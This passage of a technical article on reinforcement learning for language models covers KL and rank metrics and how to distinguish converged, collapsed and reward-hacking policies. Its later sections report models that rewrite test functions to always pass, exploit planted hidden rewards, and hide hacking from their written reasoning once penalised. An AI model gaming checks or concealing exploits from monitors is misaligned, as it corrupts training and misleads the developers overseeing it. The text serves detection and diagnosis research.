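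3. **Calculate both k1 and k3 on the same tokens.** Their averages should agree, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples. A large gap suggests too few samples, a rare spike, or tokens from a different distribution.
4. **Score the same text with both programs.** Use identical weights, repeat the test during the run, and record the largest differences as well as the average. Include some fixed text, since Li, Zhou and Lan saw collapses that a KL measured only on the sampler's own text failed to detect.
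5. **Check what has changed in the sampler.** Note how old its weights are and whether anyone has altered its number format. If outputs change after a speed-up, Verma recommends first measuring KL from the BF16 sampler and checking whether the router now picks different experts.

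## Shrinking rank of the model's internal features

Rank describes a model's internal features, while entropy and KL divergence describe its outputs, so a fall in rank might reveal damage that the outputs don't show yet. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on agents that play video games. Rank often fell when these agents failed, but it also falls in networks that work well.

### Formulas for effective rank

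To measure rank, researchers run a set of inputs through the model, record one layer's features and calculate the singular values of the resulting table. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach 99% of their total. In general, for d singular values σ in descending order and a threshold δ, the effective rank is the smallest k for which

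(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the singular values are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. The first four reach only 95% of the total, so the rank at a 1% threshold is 5. The first three reach 90%, so the rank at a 10% threshold is 3.

Another common formula has no threshold. It treats each singular value's share of the total, pᵢ, as a probability and calculates

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

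In the example the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is 1.24 nats, which gives an effective rank of 3.45, compared with 5 if all five singular values were equal.

Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives the largest ones more weight. Others use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square. The same five numbers then give very different results:

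| Formula | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 1% | 5 |
| Threshold of 1%, squared values | 4 |
| Entropy | 3.45 |
| Threshold of 10% | 3 |
| Entropy, squared values | 2.15 |
| Stable rank | 1.42 |

So two papers can report ranks of 5 and 1.42 for identical features. The measured rank also depends on the inputs. If researchers use the model's own recent outputs, the rank may fall merely because those outputs have become more alike. Using a fixed set of inputs avoids this problem.

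All of these formulas also measure the singular values relative to one another. If the largest singular value in the example grew from 5 to 500, the rank at a 1% threshold would fall from 5 to 1, even though the other four directions were as strong as before.

### Features and weight changes

Papers on language models also use "rank" to describe the changes that training makes to a model's weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the single strongest component of these changes recovers much of the trained model's reasoning behaviour. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, in the deeper layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training produced changes of lower effective rank than reinforcement learning did.

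Neither finding shows how many directions the features use. Adding a rank-1 change to a weight matrix of rank 4,000 leaves its rank at 3,999 or more. A very large change could lower the effective rank further, but a low-rank change is not by itself a sign that the features have collapsed.

### Falling rank in failing agents

The idea that falling rank is harmful gained support from value-based reinforcement learning. There, a network predicts how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the network's prediction for the next situation. The network therefore learns partly from its own earlier output, which is called bootstrapping.

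Kumar and colleagues trained such networks on Atari games and simulated robots. After an initial period of learning, rank fell. The Atari networks often ended up using only 20 to 100 of their 512 feature directions, and their scores generally dropped along with rank. Taking more training steps for each new piece of experience made rank and scores fall sooner.

Control experiments suggested that bootstrapping was the cause. Rank did not collapse when the researchers trained the network only on the rewards that actually followed, not on its own predictions. It still collapsed when they kept bootstrapping but restarted the network from scratch before each round of fitting, so accumulated damage to the weights can't be the whole explanation.

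In their simplified mathematical model, each round of fitting preserves some directions in the earlier predictions better than others, which may explain the shrinking rank. Suppose one direction keeps 90% of its strength per round and another keeps 50%, and both start at 1 in the first round and gain 1 in each later round. By the tenth round, their strengths are 6.5 and 2.0, and the gap is still growing. GRPO has no value network, so this cause doesn't apply to it.

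PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm on which GRPO builds, can have a similar problem for other reasons. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) measured the features of PPO policies in *No Representation, No Trust*. Rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight experiments with simulated robots. Scores collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. Making more passes over each batch of data sped up the decline in rank.

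In the worst cases, every unit in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to its input, so the policy gave the same, nearly uniform distribution over actions in every situation. This resembles template collapse in language models, and here too the high entropy would have looked reassuring.

PPO's clipping, which is meant to prevent sudden damage, did not help. If many situations have nearly the same features, updates from other samples can keep changing an action's probability even after clipping has excluded that action's sample.

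Moalla and colleagues also tested plasticity directly. They trained saved copies of the policy network to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network within a fixed number of steps. The remaining error rose sharply around the time rank collapsed. Adding a penalty that slowed changes in the last hidden layer reduced the collapse in performance. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although the penalty might also have helped in ways unrelated to rank.

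### Low rank in networks that work well

Rank can also fall because a network has learned to ignore what its task doesn't require. The clearest example is neural collapse, a pattern that appears when an image classifier continues training after it already gets the training examples right. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, summarise its four properties:

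1. The features of all examples in a class converge to that class's average.
2. The class averages spread out evenly.
3. The weights of the last layer line up with these averages.
4. The network assigns each example to the class with the nearest average.

A ten-class network with 512 features then uses at most ten directions. It has discarded the differences between individual cats, which it doesn't need for telling cats from dogs.

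Súkeník and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the training objective can favour even lower ranks. For ten classes, they construct a solution that uses only five directions in the middle layers, compared with ten for neural collapse, and has a lower loss. This loss includes a penalty on large weights, so the result doesn't show that the solution would classify new images better. In their experiments, a stronger weight penalty, a higher learning rate and narrower layers each led to lower rank, so two runs can differ in rank just because of their settings.

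Low rank can also be a sign of simplicity. A network that uses few directions can't represent every accidental detail of its training examples, so it has to rely on broader patterns. Kumar and colleagues noted that a falling rank usually helps supervised networks generalise, but argued that bootstrapping lowers the rank too much.

*On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) compared five value-based agents on 60 Atari games and found that the better ones generally had a lower "effective dimension". This finding does not extend the benign interpretation to reinforcement learning, because effective dimension is not a measure of rank. It depends on how far learning about one situation carries over to others. With 100 situations, a single nonzero feature always has rank 1, but its effective dimension is 1 if it has the same value in all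 of them and 100 if it is zero in all but one.

Le Lan and colleagues then added a training term designed to lower the effective dimension. The term raised scores on 17 games, but it also prevented a large loss of rank. Because the better agents kept more rank, this study supports the benign interpretation only weakly, if at all.

### A correlation that depends on the settings

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested the link between rank and performance on a much larger scale. Their agents learned only from recorded play in Atari games, a set of small diagnostic tasks called bsuite, and DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment where the agent needs memory. On Atari they compared 12 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01. They also tried 128 other changes to the settings, including different activation functions, amounts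 of data and extra training terms. These runs each lasted 20 million steps.

Higher rank correlated with higher scores across runs of one algorithm with one batch size and a few learning rates. When the comparison included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared, and in some games it almost reversed. Some low-rank agents matched the best scores from the narrow comparison, and some high-rank agents did badly.

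Much depended on the activation function, which determines how a unit responds to its input. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. A unit whose input is always negative is called dead, because it always outputs zero and training no longer changes its incoming weights. Each dead unit lowers the layer's maximum possible rank by one, so a 512-unit layer with 400 dead units has a rank of at most 112.

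Among ReLU networks playing the game Gravitar, those with above-median rank had normalised scores 1.15 higher on average than the rest. With tanh, a smoother activation function, the difference was only 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 but didn't reliably improve performance. In other comparisons too, higher rank did not go with better performance. Agents that only imitated the recorded play kept a higher rank than value-based agents but scored lower. At high strength, an extra training term kept rank from collapsing but made the agents perform worse.

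Gulcehre and colleagues found that the value-based agents could go through three phases:

| Phase | Rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviour | Drops within a few updates, sometimes below 10, then slowly recovers | Low, but the drop in rank does no harm |
| Complex behaviour | Rises, then usually levels off | High |
| Underfitting | Falls again, often to 1 | Often collapses |

Some runs did not reach the third phase, or even the second. After the same number of steps, rank was low at both the smallest and the largest learning rates, because runs with the smallest rates were still in the first phase and those with the largest had already entered the third. Counting dead units helps to tell the two phases apart, since there were few in the first and many in the third.

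The researchers also tried to use rank to choose the best learning rate without letting the agents play. They scored each choice by its regret, the gap between the chosen agent and the best one. After 2 million steps, choosing the agent with the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, while choosing the one with the fewest dead units gave 0.45. After 20 million steps the order had reversed, with 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. (The paper describes 1 as the best possible value of this measure, but it interprets the results as if lower were better, which is the usual meaning of regret.)

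An extreme collapse in rank late in training is still informative. Gulcehre and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when rank became severely low, and on bsuite they failed when it reached 1. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) conclude from this study that a very small rank at the end of training reliably identifies agents that underfit. A fall from 300 to 150 is much weaker evidence, because changing the activation function or learning rate can shift rank by more than 50.

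### Compression that makes later learning harder

A network may do well on its current task because it has discarded information irrelevant to that task, then struggle on a later task that requires it. This compression is convergence if training ends after the first task, but may count as collapse if the network has to keep learning.

Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss as a previously trained network's final loss on a new task minus that of a freshly initialised network. If the trained network's loss is 0.9 and the fresh network's is 0.6, the plasticity loss is 0.3. For a language model, random weights would be a poor baseline, since pretraining helps with nearly every new task. It would be more useful to train both the policy and its starting model on the new task and compare their final losses.

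Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset, then on all of it. During about the first 100 passes through the half dataset, stronger neural collapse went with lower final accuracy on test images. With longer initial training, neural collapse strengthened further but final accuracy changed little.

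Longer training could have caused both effects. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers trained a network until its features reached a chosen degree of collapse. The measure of variation within classes had a correlation of −0.99 with the number of training passes, so the effect of collapse was almost impossible to separate from that of training time.

A more direct test was to penalise neural collapse while the classifier trained on the half dataset. The penalty improved accuracy after both stages. Bonifazi and colleagues caution that other ways of restraining the weights might have worked as well.

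The absence of neural collapse isn't necessarily a good sign either. When the researchers trained a network on 140 tasks in a row, its features became less collapsed as its accuracy fell. The network had lost so much plasticity that it could no longer fit each task well enough for neural collapse to occur.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why networks don't recover. It proves that gradient descent can't escape from two kinds of state. In one, units are frozen because their output no longer responds to small changes in their input. In the other, units are clones with the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they produce the same output, receive the same gradient and stay identical after every update. Two clones therefore provide only one distinct feature, whatever the next task is.

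Exact clones are easy to separate in simple networks. In one experiment, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size for a single step was enough to start separating them. A small disturbance also separated clones in vision transformers, but they didn't move far apart. The researchers then trained several kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row, without deliberately creating clones. In general, dead or duplicate units became more common as effective rank and training accuracy fell.

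Joudaki and colleagues argue that the compression that helps on the current task pushes networks towards these traps. This is plausible, but low rank doesn't prove a network is trapped. If one unit always equals the sum of two others, the three have rank 2 even though no two are clones. High rank doesn't guarantee plasticity either, because their theory suggests pressure for more varied features can freeze units.

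### Rank collapse in damaged transformers

Low rank is clearly harmful when a network can no longer make distinctions that its task requires. *Force without transmission* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) deliberately produced this failure in small language models with 9 to 11 million parameters. Transformers have skip connections, which add the features entering a layer to that layer's output. Hofmann and Mäder gradually reduced the strength of these connections from 1 to 0.02. The features of different tokens then converged on a single direction, and the stable rank fell below 1.5.

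The collapsed models had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats, which was 1.73 to 1.94 nats above that of healthy models trained on the same data and barely below the 7.64 nats of a model that uses only token frequencies. Ten directions or fewer can be enough for a classifier that has only ten classes to separate, but these models had to predict the next token from a large vocabulary and could no longer distinguish the preceding tokens from one another.

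Adding a training term that rewarded higher rank didn't repair any of the models. The weights that decide which earlier tokens a layer attends to had to change, but almost none of the gradient from the added term reached them. Gradually restoring the skip connections to full strength brought the rank back in all 18 models.

Even then, rank was a poor indicator of recovery. Across all the methods of restoring the connections, 42 models regained their rank, but each finished with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than its healthy counterpart's. Part of this gap may come from the training time the models spent collapsed.

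In another experiment, Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connections intact and raised the learning rate sixteenfold for 200 steps. In all eight models, rank collapsed within ten steps and later recovered without treatment, but loss ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of undisturbed copies. A developer who checked rank only before the disturbance and after the recovery would have missed the damage.

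These experiments show how harmful a severe collapse can be, but not how likely one is in ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't weaken the skip connections.

### Rank in a language model under reinforcement learning

Results from game-playing agents may not carry over to language models. For example, the networks that Moalla and colleagues studied had no normalisation layers, which keep a layer's values within a steady range. Language models have these layers, and Joudaki and colleagues found that they help keep rank high.

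In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured rank directly in a language model. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on MiniWoB, a set of simple web tasks, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, that the model had already learned from examples. Low learning rates made no clear difference, while higher ones harmed the model. They measured rank in a late layer on about 2,000 fixed inputs, using the entropy formula with squared singular values.

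| Policy | Success | Late-layer rank |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1% | About 9 |
| Trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 | 33.3% | Near 1 |
| Trained at a learning rate of 0.00002 | 0% | About 9 or higher |

A developer who judged these two policies by rank would have put the worse one first, because the policy that failed completely had a healthy rank, while the one with a rank near 1 still completed a third of its tasks.

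Rank also gave little indication of successful training. On a different set of tasks, chosen because the model had room to improve, training raised the success rate from 20% to 42%, while rank rose only from 6.9 to 7.1. In a run that reduced the success rate to 12%, rank fell to 3.2. Each of these figures comes from a single checkpoint.

To locate the damage in the partly degraded policy, the researchers replaced one group of its weights at a time with the starting model's weights. Restoring either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights raised success on moderately hard tasks from 11% to 37% or 40%, about the starting model's level. Restoring random groups of the same size raised it to only 19% on average. In the policy that failed completely, restoring a single group was not enough to recover performance. The experiment shows which weights were involved in the partial failure,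 but not that low rank caused it, since replacing weights can change much more than rank.

The link between rank and success disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter version. At learning rates that harmed the smaller model, the larger model's late-layer rank fell to about 2, but its most probable next token still matched the starting model's on 78% to 95% of the inputs. Gan and colleagues describe these predictions as untouched, although at the low end of that range more than one in five had changed. The match broke down only at the highest learning rate, where the rank stayed high.

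The study shows that reinforcement learning can ruin a language model without lowering the rank of its late layers. It covers one benchmark and one family of models, with few checkpoints for each kind of failure, so it doesn't establish a general rule about rank in language models.

### Rank and exploitation

Gan and colleagues also checked whether their agents were gaming the reward by ending tasks early. They almost never did, and the failing agents produced invalid output instead. So rank can fall to near 1 without exploitation. Neither this study nor the work on games and classifiers measured rank in a policy known to be exploiting a flawed reward, so these studies don't show whether exploitation lowers rank. Treating a falling rank as a sign of exploitation is therefore conjecture.

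The conjecture is plausible because some exploits need very little information about the input. A policy could answer 0 to every question with hardly any features. But the majority-vote model that learned this exploit still worked out correct results in its reasoning, so it must have kept features specific to each problem. Other exploits might require additional features. For example, a policy that edits tests only when the checker won't detect the change needs information about both the task and the checker.

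Outliers in a reward model's internal features can also point to exploitation, but they are a different measurement from the rank of the policy's features. Even if exploitation tended to lower rank, low rank alone would not identify it, because rotating the features can change what they represent without changing their rank.

To test this directly, researchers could start two runs from the same model, one with a sound checker and the other with a checker that has a known loophole. They could then measure rank on one fixed set of prompts in both runs, before and after the second policy starts exploiting the loophole.

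## Evidence that tells the three states apart

Entropy, KL divergence and rank don't measure output quality, so developers need other tests to identify a policy's state. They may want to know whether the proxy reward still reflects the true goal, whether the policy has lost variety it needed, or whether it can still learn. Each question needs a different test. These tests all take more work than reading metrics off a dashboard, and they can all give misleading results.

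### Has the proxy reward parted from the goal?

The usual check compares the training reward with a held-out score. If the held-out score falls while the reward rises, the two common explanations are overfitting and exploitation. An overfitted policy has memorised its training problems and does worse on new ones. Exploitation lowers the held-out score only if a different checker grades the held-out problems, because the exploit still works on new problems graded by the same flawed checker.

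Four scores can separate these cases. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Training problems, training checker | New problems, training checker | Training problems, independent checker | New problems, independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | 90% | 88% | 89% | 87% |
| Overfitted | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Exploiting | 90% | 89% | 40% | 39% |

Overfitting makes scores differ between the two sets of problems, while exploitation makes them differ between the two checkers. The third score is often the easiest to add because the software already has the training answers and only needs to grade them again.

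The second checker must be independent of the first in the part that the exploit attacks. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking sorts exploits by whether they target surface features such as length, reasoning that nobody checks, the judge itself, or the environment where the tests run. Hidden tests catch a program that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests, but not a policy that replaces the function that runs both sets of tests. Similarly, two reward models that learned from the same human preferences may both favour long answers.

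### The coupling ratio

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, reduce the comparison to one number. They assume that each score R approaches a plateau R∞ by closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at every step. Then −ln(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line, and its slope λ measures the pace of improvement. The coupling ratio is

λ(held-out) / λ(training)

A ratio near 1 means both scores are approaching their plateaus at the same pace, and a ratio near 0 means the held-out score has stopped rising with the other score.

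Suppose the training reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in 100 steps and eventually levels off at 0.8. Its gap to that limit halves, so −ln(R∞ − R) rises by 0.69. Over the same steps, the held-out score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and it eventually levels off at 0.7. Its gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, so the negative log of the gap rises by 0.29. The coupling ratio is 0.29/0.69, or 0.42.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on grade-school maths problems, with groups of 4 or 16 answers. With groups of 4, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two of the models, and the researchers call this a signature of reward hacking. The cleanest run used groups of 16, and its ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

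"Reward hacking" is too strong a label for this evidence. The low ratios may only reflect overfitting, because the held-out problems had the same kind of answer check as the training problems. The ratios may also be noise, because with groups of four the fitted curves generally described the held-out scores poorly. The researchers attribute the poor fit to having too few evaluations.

The ratio becomes meaningless late in a run, when the training reward has almost stopped changing and the calculation divides by nearly zero. It also ignores how much each score improves. If the reward rises 40 points and the held-out score rises 2, the ratio is still 1 as long as both cover the same fraction of the distance to their plateaus per step. The ratio is also hard to use during training because the plateaus come from curves fitted to the whole run. It requires only regular held-out evaluations (every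 100 steps in this study), but a plain plot of the two scores uses the same data and is harder to misread.

### Sorting answers by advantage

A held-out score can also rise while a policy is collapsing. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines training in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student, so the student learns to write text that is likely under the teacher.

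They compared a successful run with one that collapsed. The loss curves were equally smooth, and in both runs the student's answers to each problem became more alike. The outcomes on competition problems were very different:

| Run | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
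| Collapsed, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose in both runs, so a developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have approved of the second one.

The researchers could see the problem before any training took place:

1. Sample answers from the untrained student.
2. Calculate each answer's average advantage.
3. Sort the answers by advantage and divide them into ten equal groups.
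4. Compare correctness, length and repetition across the groups.

In the successful setting, answers in the groups with higher advantage were shorter and more often correct. In the other setting, correctness stayed near zero while length and repetition rose with advantage. The teacher almost never generated such long, repetitive text, but it gave high scores to the student's.

The check needs one batch of answers and a reliable way to grade them. If the reward is pass-or-fail, the grader must also be independent of the checker used in training. Otherwise the same checker determines both correctness and advantage, so correctness automatically rises with advantage.

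A sample of answers covers only behaviour that the current model shows. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 answers will probably be missing from the sample, although training may still reinforce it. Correctness can also be uninformative when the model is weak. The student that collapsed could solve hardly any problems at the start, so length and repetition provided most of the evidence.

### Counting known exploits

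When developers know about a loophole, they can count how often the policy uses it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) made this easy by planting an exploit. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote requested short texts and received a hidden extra reward for including a certain word, such as "silver". One run cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes.

Exploits that were rare before training spread more slowly, but they could still become common. When the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of them before training and 47.7% at step 100.

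Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the word reaching half of the answers, then fell to zero. This pattern follows from arithmetic. If a share p of answers contains the word, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 at 2%, 0.50 at 50% and 0.14 again at 98%. The variance is therefore not a useful alarm, and anyone who can calculate it must already be counting the exploit.

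In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) counted exploits in programming tasks. In one setting, the prompt says that a function called run_tests will evaluate the solution but doesn't show it. The model can write its own version of run_tests, and a program earns full reward if it passes either the real tests or the model's.

The researchers labelled every answer as correct, a hack or other. They ran each test function the model wrote on a placeholder that always returns 0 and on a reference solution. They counted the function as harmful if it accepted the placeholder, rejected the reference solution or was strictly weaker than the real tests. The last criterion might include some honest but short functions.

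The onset of hacking is defined here as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. Across 325 runs, models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier when the model wrote more answers per prompt, probably because it then found rare exploits sooner. It also tended to come earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because that leaves the hard ones, where correct answers are rare, for later. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same training recipe.

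SimHack simulates this process. It stores the probability of each label for every prompt, draws some answers, and updates the probabilities with a rule learned from real runs. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The researchers also used it to choose among orderings of the training problems, and the orderings they chose reached onset 97% later on average than four standard orderings.

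The same training signals should raise more suspicion under some training recipes than under others. However, counting exploits finds only those that someone has thought to look for.

### Signals inside the reward model and the policy

A reward model's internal features might reveal exploits that nobody has listed. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each answer into a small set of features and is trained to keep only what predicts human preferences. They then measured how far the policy's answers lie from the starting model's in this feature space.

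The distance accounts for how much the starting model's answers vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 along one feature and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 is unremarkable along the first but is five standard deviations along the second. The test flags an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would lie that far out, assuming the features roughly follow a bell curve.

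The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as exploitation began. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, exploiting answers consistently appeared as outliers, while ordinary answers from the trained policy stayed close to those of the starting model.

The test requires a specially trained reward model, because in a standard one the outliers did not reliably match the exploiting answers. GPT-4 labeled the exploits using a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results give little evidence about whether the test detects subtler exploits. Outliers are also just unusual answers, so a policy that learned a new and better kind of answer might produce them too.

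*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) examines the policy's internal features instead. Wu and Tang gave two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. They also wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in the models' features between the two sides of 60 such pairs gives a "shortcut" direction. An answer's score is how far its features extend along that direction.

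The average shortcut score rose along with the rate of hacking when the models could edit the tests, but stayed flat throughout training when they couldn't. A randomly chosen hack has a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen other answer 97% of the time. For the wordiness, formality and code style directions, the figure was only 51% to 57%, barely better than chance.

This test needs only features that the model already computes and a few dozen sentence pairs. However, the evidence covers only small models and one obvious loophole. Hacks in this setting contain a rewritten test function, which a simple text search could also find, so the evidence doesn't yet show that the score can detect exploits that look like honest work.

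Wu and Tang also used the score as a penalty during training, and hacking declined. But once the score is part of the reward, it is no longer independent evidence, because a low value might mean either that the policy has stopped hacking or that its features no longer show the hacking.

### Why written reasoning is ambiguous

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some openly discuss cheating in that reasoning. Training can remove the discussion without stopping the cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

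According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was removed from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

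The reasoning had become misleading, as a rough calculation shows. If there were 100 hacks at the start, the 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have grown from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the problem was going away.

A written plan to edit the tests in the model's reasoning is still strong grounds for suspecting exploitation. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence against it, even without a penalty, because about one hack in nine had no written plan from the start.

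In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use this case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can also apply such pressure without noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at the company. Before relying on a model's reasoning, developers should therefore check whether any part of the reward could depend on it.

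### Has the policy lost variety it needed?

Developers can check for lost variety by comparing the policy's pass@k with its starting model's, or by counting solution modes. It helps to measure both, because a policy can lose some modes without a drop in pass@k, as the comparison of six training methods showed.

Pass@k takes a lot of compute at large k. Sampling 256 answers for each of 90 competition problems means generating 23,040 answers per model. A policy that always exploits the checker has a pass@k of 100% at every k, so the grader has to be independent here too.

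Chance also matters, because a model may fail a problem 256 times and solve it on the next attempt. To account for this, Cui, Yan and colleagues drew 768 more answers from the starting student whenever only the trained student had solved a problem, and they checked the reasoning by hand. Every apparent gain disappeared, either because the starting student could solve the problem after all or because the trained student's reasoning was invalid. The starting student solved 73 problems, and the students trained with two different teachers solved 65 and 63.

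The researchers gave only the starting student these extra attempts, so some of the 8 and 10 apparent losses might also disappear with more attempts. The result is good evidence that training added no new solutions on these problems, but weaker evidence that it removed old ones.

A model's answers can vary without depending on the question. The test that matches reasoning to its prompt detects the worst cases. A simpler spot check is to change one number in a problem and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The majority-vote model that answered 0 to everything would fail this check.

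### Can the policy still learn?

A flat reward curve may mean that the policy has little left to learn, or that it no longer receives a useful signal. The share of groups in which all rewards are equal helps tell these two cases apart. Ghosh and colleagues saw this share grow during training, most clearly in a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

The share is ambiguous on its own. If a policy has a 95% success rate on every prompt, all eight answers in a group of eight are correct 66% of the time. If its success rate is 5%, all eight are wrong equally often. Both policies get a signal from only about a third of their groups, but the first has mastered its problems (or found an exploit) and the second is stuck. The average reward distinguishes them, and giving the first policy harder problems and the second easier ones should restore the spread of rewards within groups.

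Ghosh and colleagues also suggest looking at when entropy falls. They consider a fall fairly harmless after the reward has levelled off, but dangerous while the reward is still rising. A fall during that rise is a good reason to look more closely, but not a reliable sign of trouble, since the GTPO runs lost their entropy early and still gained accuracy.

If suitable problems don't help, the policy may have lost plasticity. One test is to train the policy and its starting model on a new task and compare how well they learn. This takes at least two extra training runs, and preferably several at different learning rates, because one rate may suit one model better than the other. An unrelated task is a fairer test, because a task that resembles the old one gives the policy a head start that can hide a loss of plasticity.

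### Interventions as tests

States that produce the same curves can react differently when someone changes the conditions. An intervention therefore rules out explanations that watching leaves open. These are the reactions to expect:

| Intervention | Converged policy | Collapsed policy | Exploiting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the suspected loophole | Reward hardly changes | Reward hardly changes | Reward drops at once |
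| Grade the same answers with an independent checker | Score stays high | Score stays about the same | Score drops |
| Resume from an earlier checkpoint with more exploration | Reward returns to the same plateau | Reward climbs past the old plateau | Reward may do either, so the independent score has to decide |

Wu and Tang's experiments show that an intervention can add evidence. Their models first tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs couldn't pass the new ones. After about ten steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, which an observer might have mistaken for recovery. Around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that always pass.

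Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. They gave the two models easier problems, and one never went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 made hacking return sooner in both models. The original curves fit this explanation but couldn't have confirmed it.

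Cui, Yan and colleagues tested their diagnosis in a similar way. They kept the teacher, data and settings but did not train on answers that reached the length limit. The student began to degenerate as before, then recovered, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. Its average accuracy on four maths tests was 13.2%, compared with 10.2% when the overlong answers were included. The collapse had evidently depended on continuing to reinforce those answers. With two other teachers the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points, so the evidence for better accuracy is less consistent.

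An intervention meant to stop reward hacking can speed it up. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v" in its texts, which should have discouraged "silver", but hacking accelerated, apparently because the ban made the visible task harder and left the hidden reward as the easiest way to improve. If a fix doesn't lower the reward, there may have been no exploit, or the policy may still be using the same exploit or have found another.

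Resuming from an earlier checkpoint has a similar difficulty. Tai and colleagues change two settings at once when they resume, so a recovery doesn't show which change helped. Chance could also explain the recovery, since Deng and colleagues' repeated runs varied so much. A fair test would resume several times with the change and several times without it. Short branches of a run may be enough, and they take far less compute than full runs.

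### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change a developer's mind. The developer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the evidence in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the run is in exactly one of the three states.

| Evidence | Chance if converged | Chance if collapsed | Chance if exploiting | Probabilities afterwards |
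|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Entropy falls | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 69%, 21%, 10% |
| Held-out score falls while reward rises | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 21%, 25%, 54% |
| Reward drops when developers close a suspected loophole | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1%, 3%, 96% |

The last column lists convergence, collapse and exploitation in that order. Falling entropy does little to distinguish the states, because it is about equally likely in all three. A falling held-out score is much stronger evidence, because it is 18 times as likely under exploitation as under convergence.

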